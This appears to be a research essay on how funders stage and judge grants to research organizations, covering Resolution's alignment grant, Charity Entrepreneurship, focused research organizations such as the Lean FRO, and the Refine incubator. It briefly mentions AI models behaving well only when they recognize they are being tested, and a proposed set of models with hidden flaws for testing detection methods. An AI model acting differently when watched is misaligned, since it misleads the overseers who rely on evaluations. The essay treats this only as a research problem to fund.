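Resolution, the alignment nonprofit that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026, is designed to run several projects. Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute and had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, leads it. Resolution, first called Sequent, brought together researchers from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group that uses a mathematical theory of learning to study how AI models develop during training.

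Resolution's founders worry that tests of a model's behavior reveal little about what a much more capable model will do in situations nobody can test. They want reasons for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligent system. One approach would be to prove, under stated assumptions, that a training method makes unsafe behavior very unlikely if training goes on long enough. Another is to understand better how training shapes a model. Resolution plans to pursue many such ideas at once and describes them as bets, "all of which could fail." It also expects AI systems to do a growing share of the mathematics and experiments, which will require a lot of computing power.

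Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs." The base includes a small budget for grants to other groups. At launch, the founders had hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million and employ 40 to 80 people within two years, so the base alone falls within their fundraising target. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now.

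The $52 million is a tranche, but the announcement doesn't specify how many hires or how much computing would release it, or who will decide, though presumably Coefficient Giving will. If Resolution misses the condition, it will presumably keep the $108 million and grow more slowly, so its survival wouldn't be at risk.

The condition addresses uncertainty about whether Resolution can make good use of so much money. Resolution wants experienced researchers, who are scarce, and it acknowledges that it may be competing for people who could found other organizations. It pays well by nonprofit standards but can't match the shares that AI companies offer. If it struggled to hire, the extra $52 million could sit unspent while other groups went without funding. Its computing needs are also hard to predict because they depend on how much of the research AI can do.

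But growth is a weak signal of whether the research is succeeding. Suppose 90% of good organizations and 80% of bad ones would meet a growth condition. In the $10 million example, V would be about −$1.1 million, so the funder would do better to reject the project than to rely on that test.

Hiring does provide some information, because a good theorist who looks closely at an organization's plans and declines to join has probably seen a problem. High salaries and the shared assumptions of a small field weaken this signal. Computing needs probably reveal even less, since AI agents can use as much computing power on a mistaken idea as on a correct one.

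### Why not pay for results?

Coefficient Giving could have tied the $52 million to research results, but a useful milestone would have been hard to write. If the condition were a number of theorems, Resolution could meet it by using AI to prove theorems that have no bearing on real systems. Resolution considers it essential, and difficult, for automated research to distinguish real progress from apparent progress, and a funder who paid for apparent progress would make this harder. Resolution hopes that checking theory and experiments against each other will catch more mistakes than either would alone.

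A results condition could also penalize researchers for an important negative result. Resolution wants to find out whether alignment is harder than AI companies assume, and its founders chose to stay outside those companies partly so that they could say so loudly if it is. Suppose a milestone required a proof that a training method is safe, and the researchers instead proved that it can't be. They would lose $52 million despite having learned something every AI developer needs to know. A fair milestone would have to reward a convincing negative result as much as a positive one.

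Coefficient Giving may also have thought the project promising enough that an early test would do little good. It writes that it wants to "bet big from the start" where it has high conviction, and gives Resolution, its largest AI safety grant ever, as the example. This fits the case in which a project has a 50% chance of success and the funder does better by committing everything at the start. That is reasonable if the conviction is justified. However, only six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation, and the funder has been shortening its investigations generally. A funder that investigates less before a grant has more left to learn afterward, which would normally be a reason to release more of the money in stages, depending on evidence about the work.

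The growth condition could also do harm if an organization treated it as a target. Managers might hire a merely adequate researcher, or expand a computing budget early, to release the second tranche. Growth would then make stopping harder, because an organization of 80 people has more jobs to protect than one of 20. The condition does not prevent this, though there is no sign that Resolution is doing it, and the founders have strong reasons of their own to hire well.

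Resolution's structure might provide some. Like an established drug company, it has several projects, so abandoning one would not mean closing the organization. Irving could move money from a failing line of research to a better one without waiting for a funder's decision. But Resolution gives its research directors substantial freedom over what to study and whom to hire, to preserve the focus of a small team. A director who has spent years developing a theory is in much the same position as the manager of a company with one drug. To end that director's project, Irving, to whom the directors report, would have to overrule the director, possibly on ambiguous evidence.

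### The next and larger decision

The $52 million may matter less than the fundraising that follows. The launch post describes preparing to raise at least ten times the original target, which would be $1 billion to $1.5 billion, if the early exploration succeeds. According to its grant announcement, Resolution plans to seek this money from several sources after demonstrating success with partly automated theory and experiments. The $160 million would then fund the first stage of a much larger project, with roughly the same ratio of early to later money as the $1 million and $9 million in the example.

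By then, donors will need an interim measure of the research itself, because a record of hiring and spending could not justify $1 billion. They could start agreeing on one now, before anyone knows which of Resolution's bets will look good. For instance, each research team could predict how certain changes in training will affect a model's behavior on tasks it was not trained on. An outside group would train the models and check whether the predictions were better than those of experienced researchers who did not use the team's theory. Other mathematicians could check whether the assumptions behind Resolution's proofs hold for real AI systems. A well-supported finding that an approach cannot work would count as a success for the team, but not as a reason to spend more on that approach.

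A test like this might cost several million dollars, a small amount compared with the decision it would inform. It would make window dressing harder, because the team would have to commit to its predictions before seeing the results. But the outside group could test the theory only on existing models, so a donor would still have to guess at f, the chance that a method that fails on superintelligent models would pass the test.

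## Charity Entrepreneurship: choosing the idea before the founders

A health charity can usually give its donors an estimate of how much good it has done so far. Researchers work out roughly how many years of healthy life a program saves and what each year costs. Resolution's donors still lack such an estimate. Charity Entrepreneurship, the London program that picks ideas before it recruits founders, makes this kind of estimate before the charity exists. The program is run by the nonprofit Ambitious Impact, which was once called Charity Entrepreneurship itself.

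### From a thousand ideas to a few

A research round begins with a long list of ideas. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Health and Development Policy* describes a round with 256 ideas that researchers gathered from bodies such as the World Health Organization and from conversations with experts. A larger search in 2020 started with more than 1,000 ideas in four cause areas, according to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Idea Sort Report*.

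The researchers judge each idea by four methods. They estimate its cost-effectiveness, ask experts about it, score it against weighted criteria, and consider the arguments for and against it more informally. They repeat all four in more depth as they narrow the list of ideas. Charity Entrepreneurship does not rely on cost-effectiveness models alone because the models are prone to errors and can fail to adjust for what researchers already had reason to believe.

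The table combines figures from the program's research guides from 2019 to 2022. Some of the totals and the number of shallow investigations are calculated by multiplying or dividing other figures.

| Stage | Ideas examined | Time per idea | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea sort | 1,000 | 20 minutes | About 330 hours |
| Prioritization report | About 100 | 2 hours | About 200 hours |
| Shallow investigation | 15–30 | 5–10 hours | About 150 hours |
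| Deep report | 5–10 | 80 hours or more | 700–900 hours |

Charity Entrepreneurship spends more than half of its research time on the last few ideas. For a deep report, its researchers map each step from the charity's work to its effect, compare countries, interview experts, and grade the evidence. In the 2022 guide, the plan was to end with two to four recommended ideas.

One of the six new ideas for the February 2026 program was to train people who run brick kilns in South Asia. Pollution from the kilns causes an estimated 60,000 early deaths a year, and studies suggest that training can cut a kiln's emissions by about 20%. Charity Entrepreneurship estimated that a new charity could prevent the loss of one year of healthy life to illness or early death (one disability-adjusted life year, or DALY) for $150 to $320.

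### Choosing and pairing the founders

Applicants don't need to know the subject of the charity they might found. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Launch a charity that could transform animal welfare* sets out five steps for the round that begins in February 2027. Applicants fill in a short form, do two test tasks of about three hours each, record answers to interview questions, and talk to staff for an hour. In one task they build a framework for comparing their own career options, and the other tests skills that matter when founding a charity. The process takes about eight hours, so staff see far more of each person's work than Y Combinator's partners do in a ten-minute interview.

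Joey Savoie, who co-founded Ambitious Impact and ran it until late 2025, would choose an entrepreneur without research skills over a researcher without entrepreneurial skills. In *AMA with Ambitious Impact’s Co-founder & CEO Joey Savoie*, he wrote that academics had consistently struggled in the program. This is a problem for using the method in AI safety, where many would-be founders are researchers. But Savoie's founders can manage without research skills because staff have already spent at least 80 hours on the idea, while the founders of a new alignment laboratory would still have most of the research to do.

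Participants find a co-founder by trying out ideas with several other participants. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Incubation Program* lists 42 partner projects over two months, in which they practice tasks such as reviewing evidence and writing a budget. By the end, each team has a plan for its first year. Samantha Kagel, the current chief executive, says in Coefficient Giving's *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026) that staff now try to bring out conflict early. They watch whether a pair resolves it well or should separate, because co-founder trouble is a common reason good ideas fail.

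Savoie found that the choice of co-founders predicted a charity's results better than the choice of idea or anything else the program could track. The program puts every idea through the same long selection before founders see it, so the remaining ideas may differ less in quality than the founders do. If the program also offered founders the ideas it had rejected, the choice of idea would probably matter much more.

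At the end of the program, teams present their plans to a network of donors, who commit funding within a week. Recent grants have ranged from $150,000 to $190,000. The program's own page says about 95% of projects get a grant, while Coefficient Giving puts the figure at roughly 85% of participants. Because nearly every team is funded, the funding decision does little to identify which charities will succeed. Most of the selection happens earlier, when staff choose ideas and people, and later, when a charity has results and needs more money.

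### Fifty charities and how they have done

Since 2018 the program has launched more than 50 charities. By 2025 they had raised over $68 million in all, about $19 for every dollar of the $3.6 million they received in seed grants.

In March 2023, Charity Entrepreneurship's *After launch how are CE charities progressing* estimated that 40% of the 23 charities launched by then were at least as cost-effective as the strongest charities in their fields, such as those that the evaluators GiveWell and Animal Charity Evaluators recommend. Another 40% were doing some good but had not reached that level, or were too new to judge. The other 20% had closed or might close. In September 2025, Savoie gave a lower figure for success, saying that about a third become leaders in their field. Kagel said in 2026 that about a quarter close within two years, and thought the share could be higher, because people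 and money stuck in a mediocre charity could do more elsewhere.

Savoie compared the one-third success rate with roughly one in ten for similar charities that started elsewhere. Nobody has tested this by comparing the program's founders with applicants it narrowly rejected, as Hallen and colleagues did for accelerators. Savoie thinks part of the advantage comes from reputation, since some funders prefer the program's charities to identical ones from outside it.

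The program's headline figures for people and animals reached are much less useful. Coefficient Giving's article gives 75 million people and 1 billion animals, while the program's current page gives more than 35 million people and more than 10 billion animals. A commenter on the 2023 update wrote that $10,000 could reach a million people in Uganda with any message at all. A staff member largely agreed but said the real impact of such young charities was hard to measure.

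### Lead paint in Malawi

The Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP) is probably the program's best-known success. Lead in paint harms children's health and intelligence for life, and very few people were working on the problem when the program's researchers looked into it. The idea also suited a small new charity because regulators often didn't oppose banning leaded paint but lacked the information and technical help to do it. LEEP could test paint and show them what to do.

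LEEP started in 2020 and secured its first policy change, in Malawi, after eight months. The 2023 update estimated that this change would reduce lead poisoning in about 215,000 children and avert the equivalent of 43,000 DALYs, or about ten weeks of healthy life per child. LEEP was working in ten countries by 2023, and by 2026 it was working with governments in more than 40 to protect an estimated 50 million children. Ambitious Impact credits LEEP's success with helping to draw attention to lead poisoning, and funders have since directed about $100 million to the problem.

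The DALY figures are predictions that depend on paint makers obeying the rules and on Malawi not having been about to act anyway. The second condition affects counterfactual impact, the difference a charity makes compared with what would have happened without it. If the Malawi program cost $250,000, an invented figure, each DALY averted would cost about $6. An even chance that the government would have done the same without LEEP would double the cost to about $12, and getting only half of the expected benefit would double it again to about $23. This is still much cheaper than the $150 to $320 for brick kilns, so the case for LEEP would hold even if the estimates contained some large errors.

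The Maternal Health Initiative closed after the estimate behind it turned out to be wrong. The charity was based on a large body of research on help for women after childbirth, but when the founders collected their own data, they learned that earlier studies had measured the wrong outcomes. Kagel is fairly happy with this failure because the founders found the mistake and other charities can learn from it.

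### How an estimate can replace revenue

A charity gets little market feedback, because the people it serves don't pay for it and the donors who do may never see the results. Kagel thinks this generally makes charities less efficient than companies.

A cost-effectiveness estimate can do part of what sales do for a company. Suppose a charity spends $300,000 on health visits and averts 1,000 DALYs, at $300 each. The next year it halves the length of the visits, spends the same amount and averts 1,500, at $200 each. The founders learn that shorter visits work better, as a shop might learn from its sales. Donors can compare the $200 with other charities' figures and decide whether to renew their funding.

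The estimate can also attract funding if outsiders believe it. Ansh, another of the program's charities, trains hospital nurses in India to help parents hold premature babies against their skin, which cuts deaths by around 30% compared with standard care in an incubator. Ansh estimated that it saved 150 lives in its first year, and GiveWell later granted it nearly $2 million to expand.

Charities collect the data used to estimate their own impact, and Ambitious Impact's assessments of its charities draw heavily on what they report to it each year. Ambitious Impact's trustees include founders who went through its program and one of its own former co-founders, according to its annual report (Ambitious Impact, 2025). These people know the work well, but they have reasons to want it to look successful.

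A commenter on the 2023 update raised a subtler problem that would remain even if everyone were honest. If the program chooses ideas for their high estimated cost-effectiveness and then judges the charities by the same estimates, it will always appear to succeed. Suppose 100 ideas would all avert a DALY for $100, but a third of the estimates come out at $50, a third at $100 and a third at $200. The researchers pick ten of the ideas estimated at $50, and all ten turn out to be half as cost-effective as expected. The commenter pointed out that an independent test has to leave out the data behind the original choice, but did not seriously want the program to ignore its earlier research.

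Savoie accepted that this was a real concern for any organization that starts charities, but preferred to rely on outside evaluators such as GiveWell, which do their own research and have no stake in the program. This answer works well for Ansh, but less well for charities whose effects take many years to appear, because an outside evaluator can't observe those effects either.

Ambitious Impact's 2026 guide to types of charity separates ideas that mainly need good execution from those that depend on persuading powerful people, and proven ideas from exploratory ones. Finding a workable model for an exploratory idea can easily take two to five years. A group that tries to change policy may seem to achieve nothing for years before it gets an opening, and pressure from funders for early wins can damage the relationships it will need. Ambitious Impact suggests giving exploratory charities larger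 seed grants, and counts a better understanding of the problem as a kind of early success. At that stage, donors have to judge how much the founders have learned, without a standard way to measure it.

### Why the program has stayed out of AI

The guide lists AI and biological risks among the outcomes a charity might work on. The program's most closely related research so far was a round on large-scale global health threats, which began with about 300 ideas. Charity Entrepreneurship has also invited people who want to start biosecurity charities to get in touch. But none of the six new ideas for February 2026 concerned AI, and the areas Kagel mentioned for future research were health systems, economic growth, mental health and family planning.

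Yanni (2023) argued in *Why isn't there a Charity Entrepreneurship program for AI Safety?* that there were far more talented people in the field than jobs for them. Savoie replied that Charity Entrepreneurship did not expect to work on AI however much money was available, and had turned down many offers of funding for it. Savoie wrote that no one on the staff ranked AI as the most important cause, for reasons that varied but clustered around "something close to epistemic scepticism," meaning doubt about how much anyone can know in this area.

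In *Ambitious Impact launches a for-profit accelerator*, Yanni returned to the subject and suspected that insiders knew of difficulties they would not discuss in public. Several commenters preferred the simpler explanation that the staff didn't think AI safety was the best use of their time. Training for Good, one of the program's charities, was by then running two AI fellowships, though it had not started with that focus.

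A program built on cost-effectiveness would understandably hesitate to start AI safety groups, because their impact is so hard to estimate. Suppose a new group that audits AI companies costs $2 million, and the catastrophe it hopes to prevent would kill 8 billion people. If the group lowers the chance of that catastrophe by one in a million, it saves 8,000 lives on average, at $250 each. If it lowers the chance by one in a billion, it saves eight, at $250,000 each. It would be one of the best charities in the world at $250 per life and a poor one at $250,000, and the group couldn't measure anything in its first few years that would show which estimate is right.

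In the 2025 discussion, Savoie said that such a model should get less weight the more uncertain it is, because further evidence usually brings an estimate closer to no effect. The usual reply is that a small chance of preventing an enormous disaster can be worth a lot even after a large discount. That may be right, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two safety charities, because a researcher whose estimates are uncertain by a factor of 1,000 can't tell which charity is twice as good.

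Savoie's other reason applied to anyone who wanted to copy the program. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Tips for people considering starting new incubators* argued in 2023 that new incubators often fail to address what actually prevents good charities from starting. Savoie told Yanni that several groups had already tried to incubate organizations for AI safety or the long-term future without producing much, and recommended one group's account of why it closed.

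### The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Fellowship

That group was the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project, which ran from April 2020 to May 2021. Jade Leung, Ben Clifford and Rebecca Kagan wanted to help people start organizations that would benefit humanity over the very long term, including ones that reduce risks from AI. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, made two grants totaling $680,000 for the project, which spent less than half of the money.

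Its main trial was a part-time fellowship in the fall of 2020. Ten people joined without a fixed plan and spent ten weeks exploring ideas, with weekly coaching and introductions to advisers. One dropped out, and the rest formed seven teams, five of them with only one member. The teams could ask a panel of funders for up to $100,000. Two didn't apply and two were rejected. The other three were offered $53,000, $30,000 and $16,000, but only one fellow took the money, to study practical protections against dangers such as nuclear war and bad air. The fellowship cost about $80,000, including staff time.

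The fellows enjoyed the program, but the funders did not fully trust them to succeed on their own and preferred small grants with frequent checks, partly because a badly run project in this field could do harm. Leung, Clifford and Kagan later thought they had been too enthusiastic about the fellows and should have challenged them more on the limits of their expertise.

In the spring of 2021 they tried starting with the idea. They chose 15 promising ideas, found a respected adviser for each, and contacted 50 possible founders. About a quarter of them applied, so people were willing to work on someone else's idea. But advisers assessed candidates for only one of the 15 ideas. Some advisers lost interest as they discussed the details, and many ideas needed more development before anyone could tell how valuable they would be.

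The project closed mainly because two of its three founders left, one for another job and one for graduate school, and the third didn't want to continue alone. The founders also disagreed about how promising the work was, and said some of them might have stayed if it had gone better.

This was not a fair test of Charity Entrepreneurship's method, because the fellows began without a researched idea. Most of the 15 ideas in the second trial came with explanations of one sentence to a few paragraphs, compared with 80 hours or more of research in London. The second trial's failure suggests that a program copying the method can't leave out the research. Leung, Clifford and Kagan seem to have drawn a similar lesson, since they were most hopeful about specialized programs in which people who know one field, such as AI safety, develop the ideas and then launch organizations. They were pessimistic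 about a Y Combinator for long-term-future startups, because there were fewer than 20 to choose from and failures could hurt outsiders.

They also worried about a shortage of founders. Of more than 250 survey respondents, fewer than 25 had a strong record in both entrepreneurship and work on the long-term future. The commenter An1lam thought this was the wrong standard, because many founders of successful organizations had never founded one before, and nobody would need an incubator if there were plenty of experienced founders. An1lam also thought the project worried too much about harm and encouraged too much strategizing and too little building.

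Leung replied that founders should show they had thought carefully about possible harm, but did not have to avoid every risky project. Another commenter pointed out that Dropbox's founders could become experts by building the product, but learning this way in AI or biology could be dangerous. Whether a team can safely learn this way probably depends on the project. An inexperienced team can safely learn by running a training course, but not by handling details of how to make a virus more dangerous.

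### Recommending problems instead of solutions

Ambitious Impact (AIM) has recently changed its method for animal welfare, a field that has some of the same difficulties as AI safety. *AIM’s new approach to incubating for the animals (applications open!)* explains that animal welfare has far fewer proven interventions than global health. For the round starting in February 2027, AIM's researchers will therefore recommend mostly "frontier problems," which are large and solvable but have no obvious ready-made solution. They are comparing more than 100 of these problems by criteria such as scale, evidence, likely opposition, and whether they can already see several solutions worth testing.

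Founders who choose a frontier problem will have three more months, with a stipend and a travel and research budget, before they ask for seed money. They start with a plan for meeting the people involved and testing possible solutions. The Apollo essay proposed a similar arrangement for safety startups, with a paid period of exploration before founders commit. The first of these teams will seek seed funding in July 2027, so there are no results yet.

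An AI safety program could also choose ideas before founders, without first calculating the cost per life saved. Its researchers might pick a problem, such as models behaving well only when they recognize that they are being tested, explain why existing work falls short, and pay two pairs of founders to try different approaches. Some newer programs already use parts of this method. Catalyze Impact says it was modeled on Charity Entrepreneurship, and Project Tailwind publishes a list of initiatives it would like founders to start.

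Choosing problems would still be harder in AI safety than in animal welfare, where the researchers look for problems that funders, farmers or shoppers would pay to have solved. A safety program that used this test would tend to choose problems that AI companies already want to fix and have staff to work on. Pairing founders would be much easier to copy. Two people who spend eight weeks writing budgets and criticizing each other's plans will learn whether they can work together, even if nobody can yet measure what their organization will achieve.

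## Focused research organizations and Refine: startup methods for research with no product

Even well-matched founders need a way to tell whether their research is succeeding, and they can't judge by sales if they give the results away. Convergent Research, an American nonprofit, starts startup-like organizations for this kind of research, but only when someone can describe the finished product in advance. Refine, an incubator that ran once, in 2022, tried a version of Y Combinator for alignment researchers who didn't yet know what they would work on.

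### What a focused research organization builds

A focused research organization (FRO) is a nonprofit with a fixed lifespan and a full-time team that builds a tool or data set for other scientists. Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques proposed the idea in a 2020 policy memo for the Federation of American Scientists. In *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups* (Nature, 2022), Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues suggested total funding of $20 million to $100 million over about five years. Each FRO would work toward predefined milestones, such as improving a measurement system's resolution tenfold or collecting a set amount of data.

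Neither universities nor companies tend to take on projects like these. A young academic needs publications, but may get none from three years of improving software that other people use. A company could afford the engineers, but it can't easily charge for a tool whose main value comes from everyone using it freely.

Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research in 2021 to start and oversee FROs. They write in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (2025) that they looked for projects that 10 to 30 people could finish in three to seven years for $20 million to $50 million. A team of 20 that costs $250,000 per person each year, including equipment, would spend $25 million in five years. Actual spending seems to be in this range, as *NSF experiments with new kind of science funding* (2026) reports that Convergent has spent almost $400 million on a dozen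 FROs, or about $33 million each.

Most research doesn't suit a focused research organization (FRO). In FAS's *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, Marblestone says a project probably isn't right for an FRO if an existing institution could do it with more money. He tells founders to say what they will build, not just what question they will investigate. E11 Bio, for example, wants to make it a hundred times cheaper to map the wiring of a brain. Another FRO, the Parallel Squared Technology Institute, has already made the large-scale study of proteins 27 times more cost-effective.

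When the time is up, an FRO closes or hands its work to a more permanent home, such as a foundation, a government body or a company. Rodriques regards five years as a guideline and would accept three or seven. A planned ending might reduce a problem in the cancer drug study, where managers seemed to keep developing weak drugs to save their companies. Staff at an FRO expect to leave eventually, but if a five-year project stopped in its second year, they would still lose the remaining three years of work.

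### Why Convergent stopped using rigid milestones

Convergent modeled many of its early milestones on those of DARPA, the US defense research agency, which writes numerical targets into its contracts. Marblestone and Gamick found that teams could rarely predict the right targets several years ahead. The usual startup measures didn't fit either, because an FRO may have no revenue or users while it is still building. Convergent now asks each team to keep a clear long-term goal and revise its short-term goals several times a year.

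The table applies Convergent's kinds of goals to an invented FRO that is building a device to let inspectors check whether a data center's AI chips were used in a large training run. Countries could use the device to verify an agreement to limit such runs.

| Kind of goal | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impact target | Describe what the field should be able to do at the end | Inspectors can check any large data center for less than $100 per chip |
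| Go/no-go point | Test the premise, and perhaps end the project | After nine months, a hired team gets four weeks to fool the prototype |
| Intermediate milestone | Build confidence or prompt a change of approach | The device slows a chip by less than 2% |
| Quarterly objective | Organize the next few months | Recruit a hardware security engineer |

The team doesn't know at the start which design will work, and may have to abandon two or three. But it can describe the finished device well enough for an outsider to check whether the team has succeeded.

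A donor could pay for the first nine months and wait for the hired team's report before funding the rest. Marblestone and Gamick want more funding that starts with just enough money to find out whether a full-sized FRO is practical. The National Science Foundation adopted a similar structure in May 2026 for X-Labs, through which it plans to spend $1.5 billion on independent research organizations over ten years. A project gets $1.5 million in its first year, and the agency then selects some for up to $50 million more over the next two to three years.

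This works only if the funder is willing to stop funding. Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that had proposed the X-Labs model, told APS News (2026) that "it's not a true experiment unless there's some way for the thing to fail." Convergent has to balance holding its FROs to their most important milestones, which it can do as a member of their boards, with helping them raise money and argue for changes of plan.

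Founders need help with management as well as milestones. Marblestone says that academics often don't know how they would manage $50 million and a professional engineering team, and Convergent now recommends executive coaches and experienced operations staff early on. Rodriques warns against treating guaranteed funding as permission to work quietly for five years. He wants FROs to publish early and, even when they don't need money, talk regularly to funders, because the criticism helps them improve faster. This criticism partly replaces the feedback a startup would get from customers.

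Almost all of this evidence comes from people who invented or run the model. Jenn Gustetic of the Institute for Progress, which supports the model, concedes that there is little good evidence comparing different ways of funding research.

### The Lean FRO

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs so that a computer can check every step. Leonardo de Moura created it in 2013. In 2023 he and Sebastian Ullrich, who had just written a doctoral thesis on the current version, founded the Lean FRO under Convergent. They aimed to make Lean faster, easier to use and better at filling in routine parts of a proof, and to make the project self-sustaining within about five years.

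The early money included $5 million from Simons Foundation International, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). In July 2025 Alex Gerko, who founded the trading firm XTX Markets, gave another $5 million to the FRO and the same amount to a separate group that maintains Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Amazon's donation in July 2026 was the largest in the FRO's history, so it must have been more than $5 million. The three gifts to the FRO total more than $15 million. Breitner's *Report from the FRO* (2025) lists about 20 people on the team in October 2025.

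The Lean FRO publishes its milestones. The table compares some of those for August 2025 to July 2026 with its next roadmap, which begins in September 2026.

| Promised by July 2026 | Position in the next roadmap |
|---|---|
| A near-final version 1.0 of the standard library, the basic code that Lean programs rely on | Fundamental modules are still moving toward a stable form |
| A tool that formats code automatically | Promised again |
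| A compiler that can store data in a faster part of memory | Design comes first, and building starts in early 2027 |
| Software that turns one source document into both a PDF and a web page | Working |
| A first version of Lean that runs entirely in a web browser | In testing with outside users |

The record is mixed, but anyone can check it. The team also delivered a good deal outside this list. De Moura's *The State of Lean* lists 12 releases in 2025, with a new compiler, a much stronger tool for automating proofs, and autocompletion that runs 3.5 times faster.

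The FRO limited its new roadmap to six months, saying that the field is changing too quickly to plan a year ahead. It also turned down a frequent request for debugging tools, on the grounds that AI agents are already very good at finding and fixing bugs. AI agents now write many of the proofs that Lean checks, and the team is adapting its error messages and documentation to suit them. The team would have found these changes harder to make if donors had tied their money to a detailed list written in 2023.

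Lean has become far more important since the FRO began. In September 2026 alone, Anthropic announced a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and an OpenAI model helped establish a stronger result about gaps between prime numbers, which was also formalized in Lean. It is hard to say how much of this the FRO caused. When it began, Lean was ten years old and volunteers had already built a large library for it. AI companies needed a way to check proofs and would probably have used Lean without the FRO, though perhaps a slower and less convenient version.

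Some companies that rely on Lean have chosen to pay for it. Harmonic's *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO* describes Lean as the backbone of its work on mathematical AI. Harmonic could have used Lean without paying, so its gift is evidence that it values the tool, much as a subscription would be. But most users of a free tool never give anything, and a small safety group might find the tool very useful and have no money to donate.

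The Lean FRO is in its fourth year and has not yet reached its planned end. Its second-year roadmap describes it eventually becoming a foundation like those that support Linux and the programming language Rust.

### FROs and AI safety

Lean has some value for AI safety, because people can also use it to prove that software behaves as intended. Marblestone and Gamick hope that AI will make such proofs cheap enough to improve computer security. But none of the ten American FROs on Convergent Research's list has AI safety as its main purpose. Of the two listed under "artificial intelligence", one works on machine-readable models of the human mind and the other, E11 Bio, on brain mapping. E11 Bio has promoted its work as useful for alignment in an essay that Marblestone wrote with one of its scientists.

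The closest attempt so far began in Britain in 2025, when Convergent and ARIA, a UK government agency that funds ambitious research, asked for FRO proposals and received nearly 100. Five teams won places in a six-month residency, where they turned their ideas into multi-year plans. One worked on hardware for governing AI systems. Convergent Research's *UK FRO Residency Symposium* lists "Hardware for trustworthy AI" among the topics for its pitch day that December.

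ARIA's *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026) announced two winners in April. Meridial received £14 million for a microscope that tracks connections in living brains, and Echo Labs received £7 million to measure and forecast the condition of ecosystems. The AI hardware team was among the three of five teams that missed out, so the result may be weak evidence about its idea. Convergent is now looking into FROs for several problems, including controlling AI systems.

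Some safety projects would fit the format well. A team could promise a public collection of 1,000 AI models, each with a known hidden flaw, for other researchers to test their detection methods on. A roadmap for a new theory of why models develop such flaws would be much harder to write.

### Refine: an incubator for new research directions

Refine aimed for that second sort of result. Adam Shimi ran it at Conjecture, a London alignment company, with money from the charitable Long-Term Future Fund. It supported conceptual alignment research, which tries to work out what the alignment problem is and what could solve it, mostly through reasoning rather than experiments.

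In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), Shimi argues that no existing approach seemed likely to solve the whole alignment problem, so the field needed many more kinds of attempts. Most training programs paired newcomers with established researchers. Shimi thought the newcomers then learned to see the problem as their mentors did, which made it hard for them to find a very different approach. People who worked alone avoided this but got almost no feedback.

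Startup incubators such as Y Combinator inspired Refine. Shimi looked first for people who were "relentlessly resourceful," Paul Graham's description of a good founder, and then for unusual ideas and ways of thinking. The five participants were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already had close ties to the field, two had thought a lot about alignment on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

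The program ran from August to October 2022, first in France and then in London, and paid for travel, housing and a stipend. The participants spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on different views of the alignment problem. For the next ten weeks, each of them repeated the same cycle:

1. The participant developed an idea and discussed it with Shimi, who looked for its assumptions, its interesting parts and its limits.
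2. If the idea was irrelevant, less urgent than others or impossible to extend, they closed it. The participant wrote up what they had learned and started on something new.
3. If the idea survived, the participant went on to the questions that the discussion had raised.

Shimi acted as a generalist mentor who could criticize almost any approach without steering people toward a particular one. Five established researchers agreed to read some of the work at the end and say whether it excited them.

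### None out of five

Shimi published a retrospective, *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), a few weeks after the program ended. Refine aimed to create researchers with their own radically different agendas, and Shimi judged that none of its five participants had met that goal. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from existing approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

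The participants had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. *Refine* (Ruby, 2022) lists several, including Bricman's proposal to tie an AI model's internal representations to human ones. All five participants said they would highly recommend the program and that it had been more useful than what they would have done otherwise. Established researchers told Shimi that the participants had come to understand the problem deeply, although some of these researchers had criticisms and some of the participants had worked on alignment before.

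Shimi blamed the result on three things. Refine had advertised on websites and chat groups already used by people interested in alignment, so it had little chance of reaching linguists or sociologists. It should also have selected more strictly for people who could generate their own ideas, cope with working alone, and change their minds after mistakes. Finally, the program spent too long on Shimi's own theories and on feedback, and should have started with a brief survey of existing research and exercises in finding its flaws.

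Shimi also came to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions, because it left the hardest question, what would solve alignment, for those people to answer later. Shimi had a plan for working on that question directly and thought other people were better at running training programs, and Refine did not run a second cohort.

Shimi expected most or all of the five to make useful contributions eventually. The score of zero described only where they stood within weeks of finishing.

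Later programs have taken over parts of Refine's work. Shimi shared some lessons with the organizers of MATS, which continued to match each fellow with a mentor. A commenter who had attended the MATS pilot remembered it as more open-ended than the later program. Shimi thought the remaining gap was reaching people with very different backgrounds. He hoped that PIBBSS, a fellowship for researchers from other fields, might fill it, although it too had struggled to attract social scientists. MATS now also has mentors for people who want to start organizations. One of them, described in MATS's *Nora Ammann (ARIA)*, offers fellows a choice of directions, such as building society's ability to recover from shocks caused by AI. This gives founders more freedom than an ordinary apprenticeship, but the mentor still provides the starting point.

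### Can a funder stage a search by the questions it answers?

Refine's goal of "radically different" agendas would have made a poor milestone. It required only that an agenda differ radically from existing ones, so a participant could have met it with an idea that was new but useless. Shimi could also reasonably have judged the results less strictly. If truly new directions are very rare, even a well-run program will mostly produce variations on existing work, some of which may be valuable.

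A funder might answer that exploratory work can proceed one question at a time, without a known end point. Suppose a researcher thinks that a model's goals leave a recognizable pattern in its internal activity. The first grant pays to look for the pattern in ten small models. If it appears, a second grant pays to check whether it also appears in models trained differently. A clear negative result at either stage saves the cost of the next one, as with Flagship's killer experiments and Convergent's go/no-go points.

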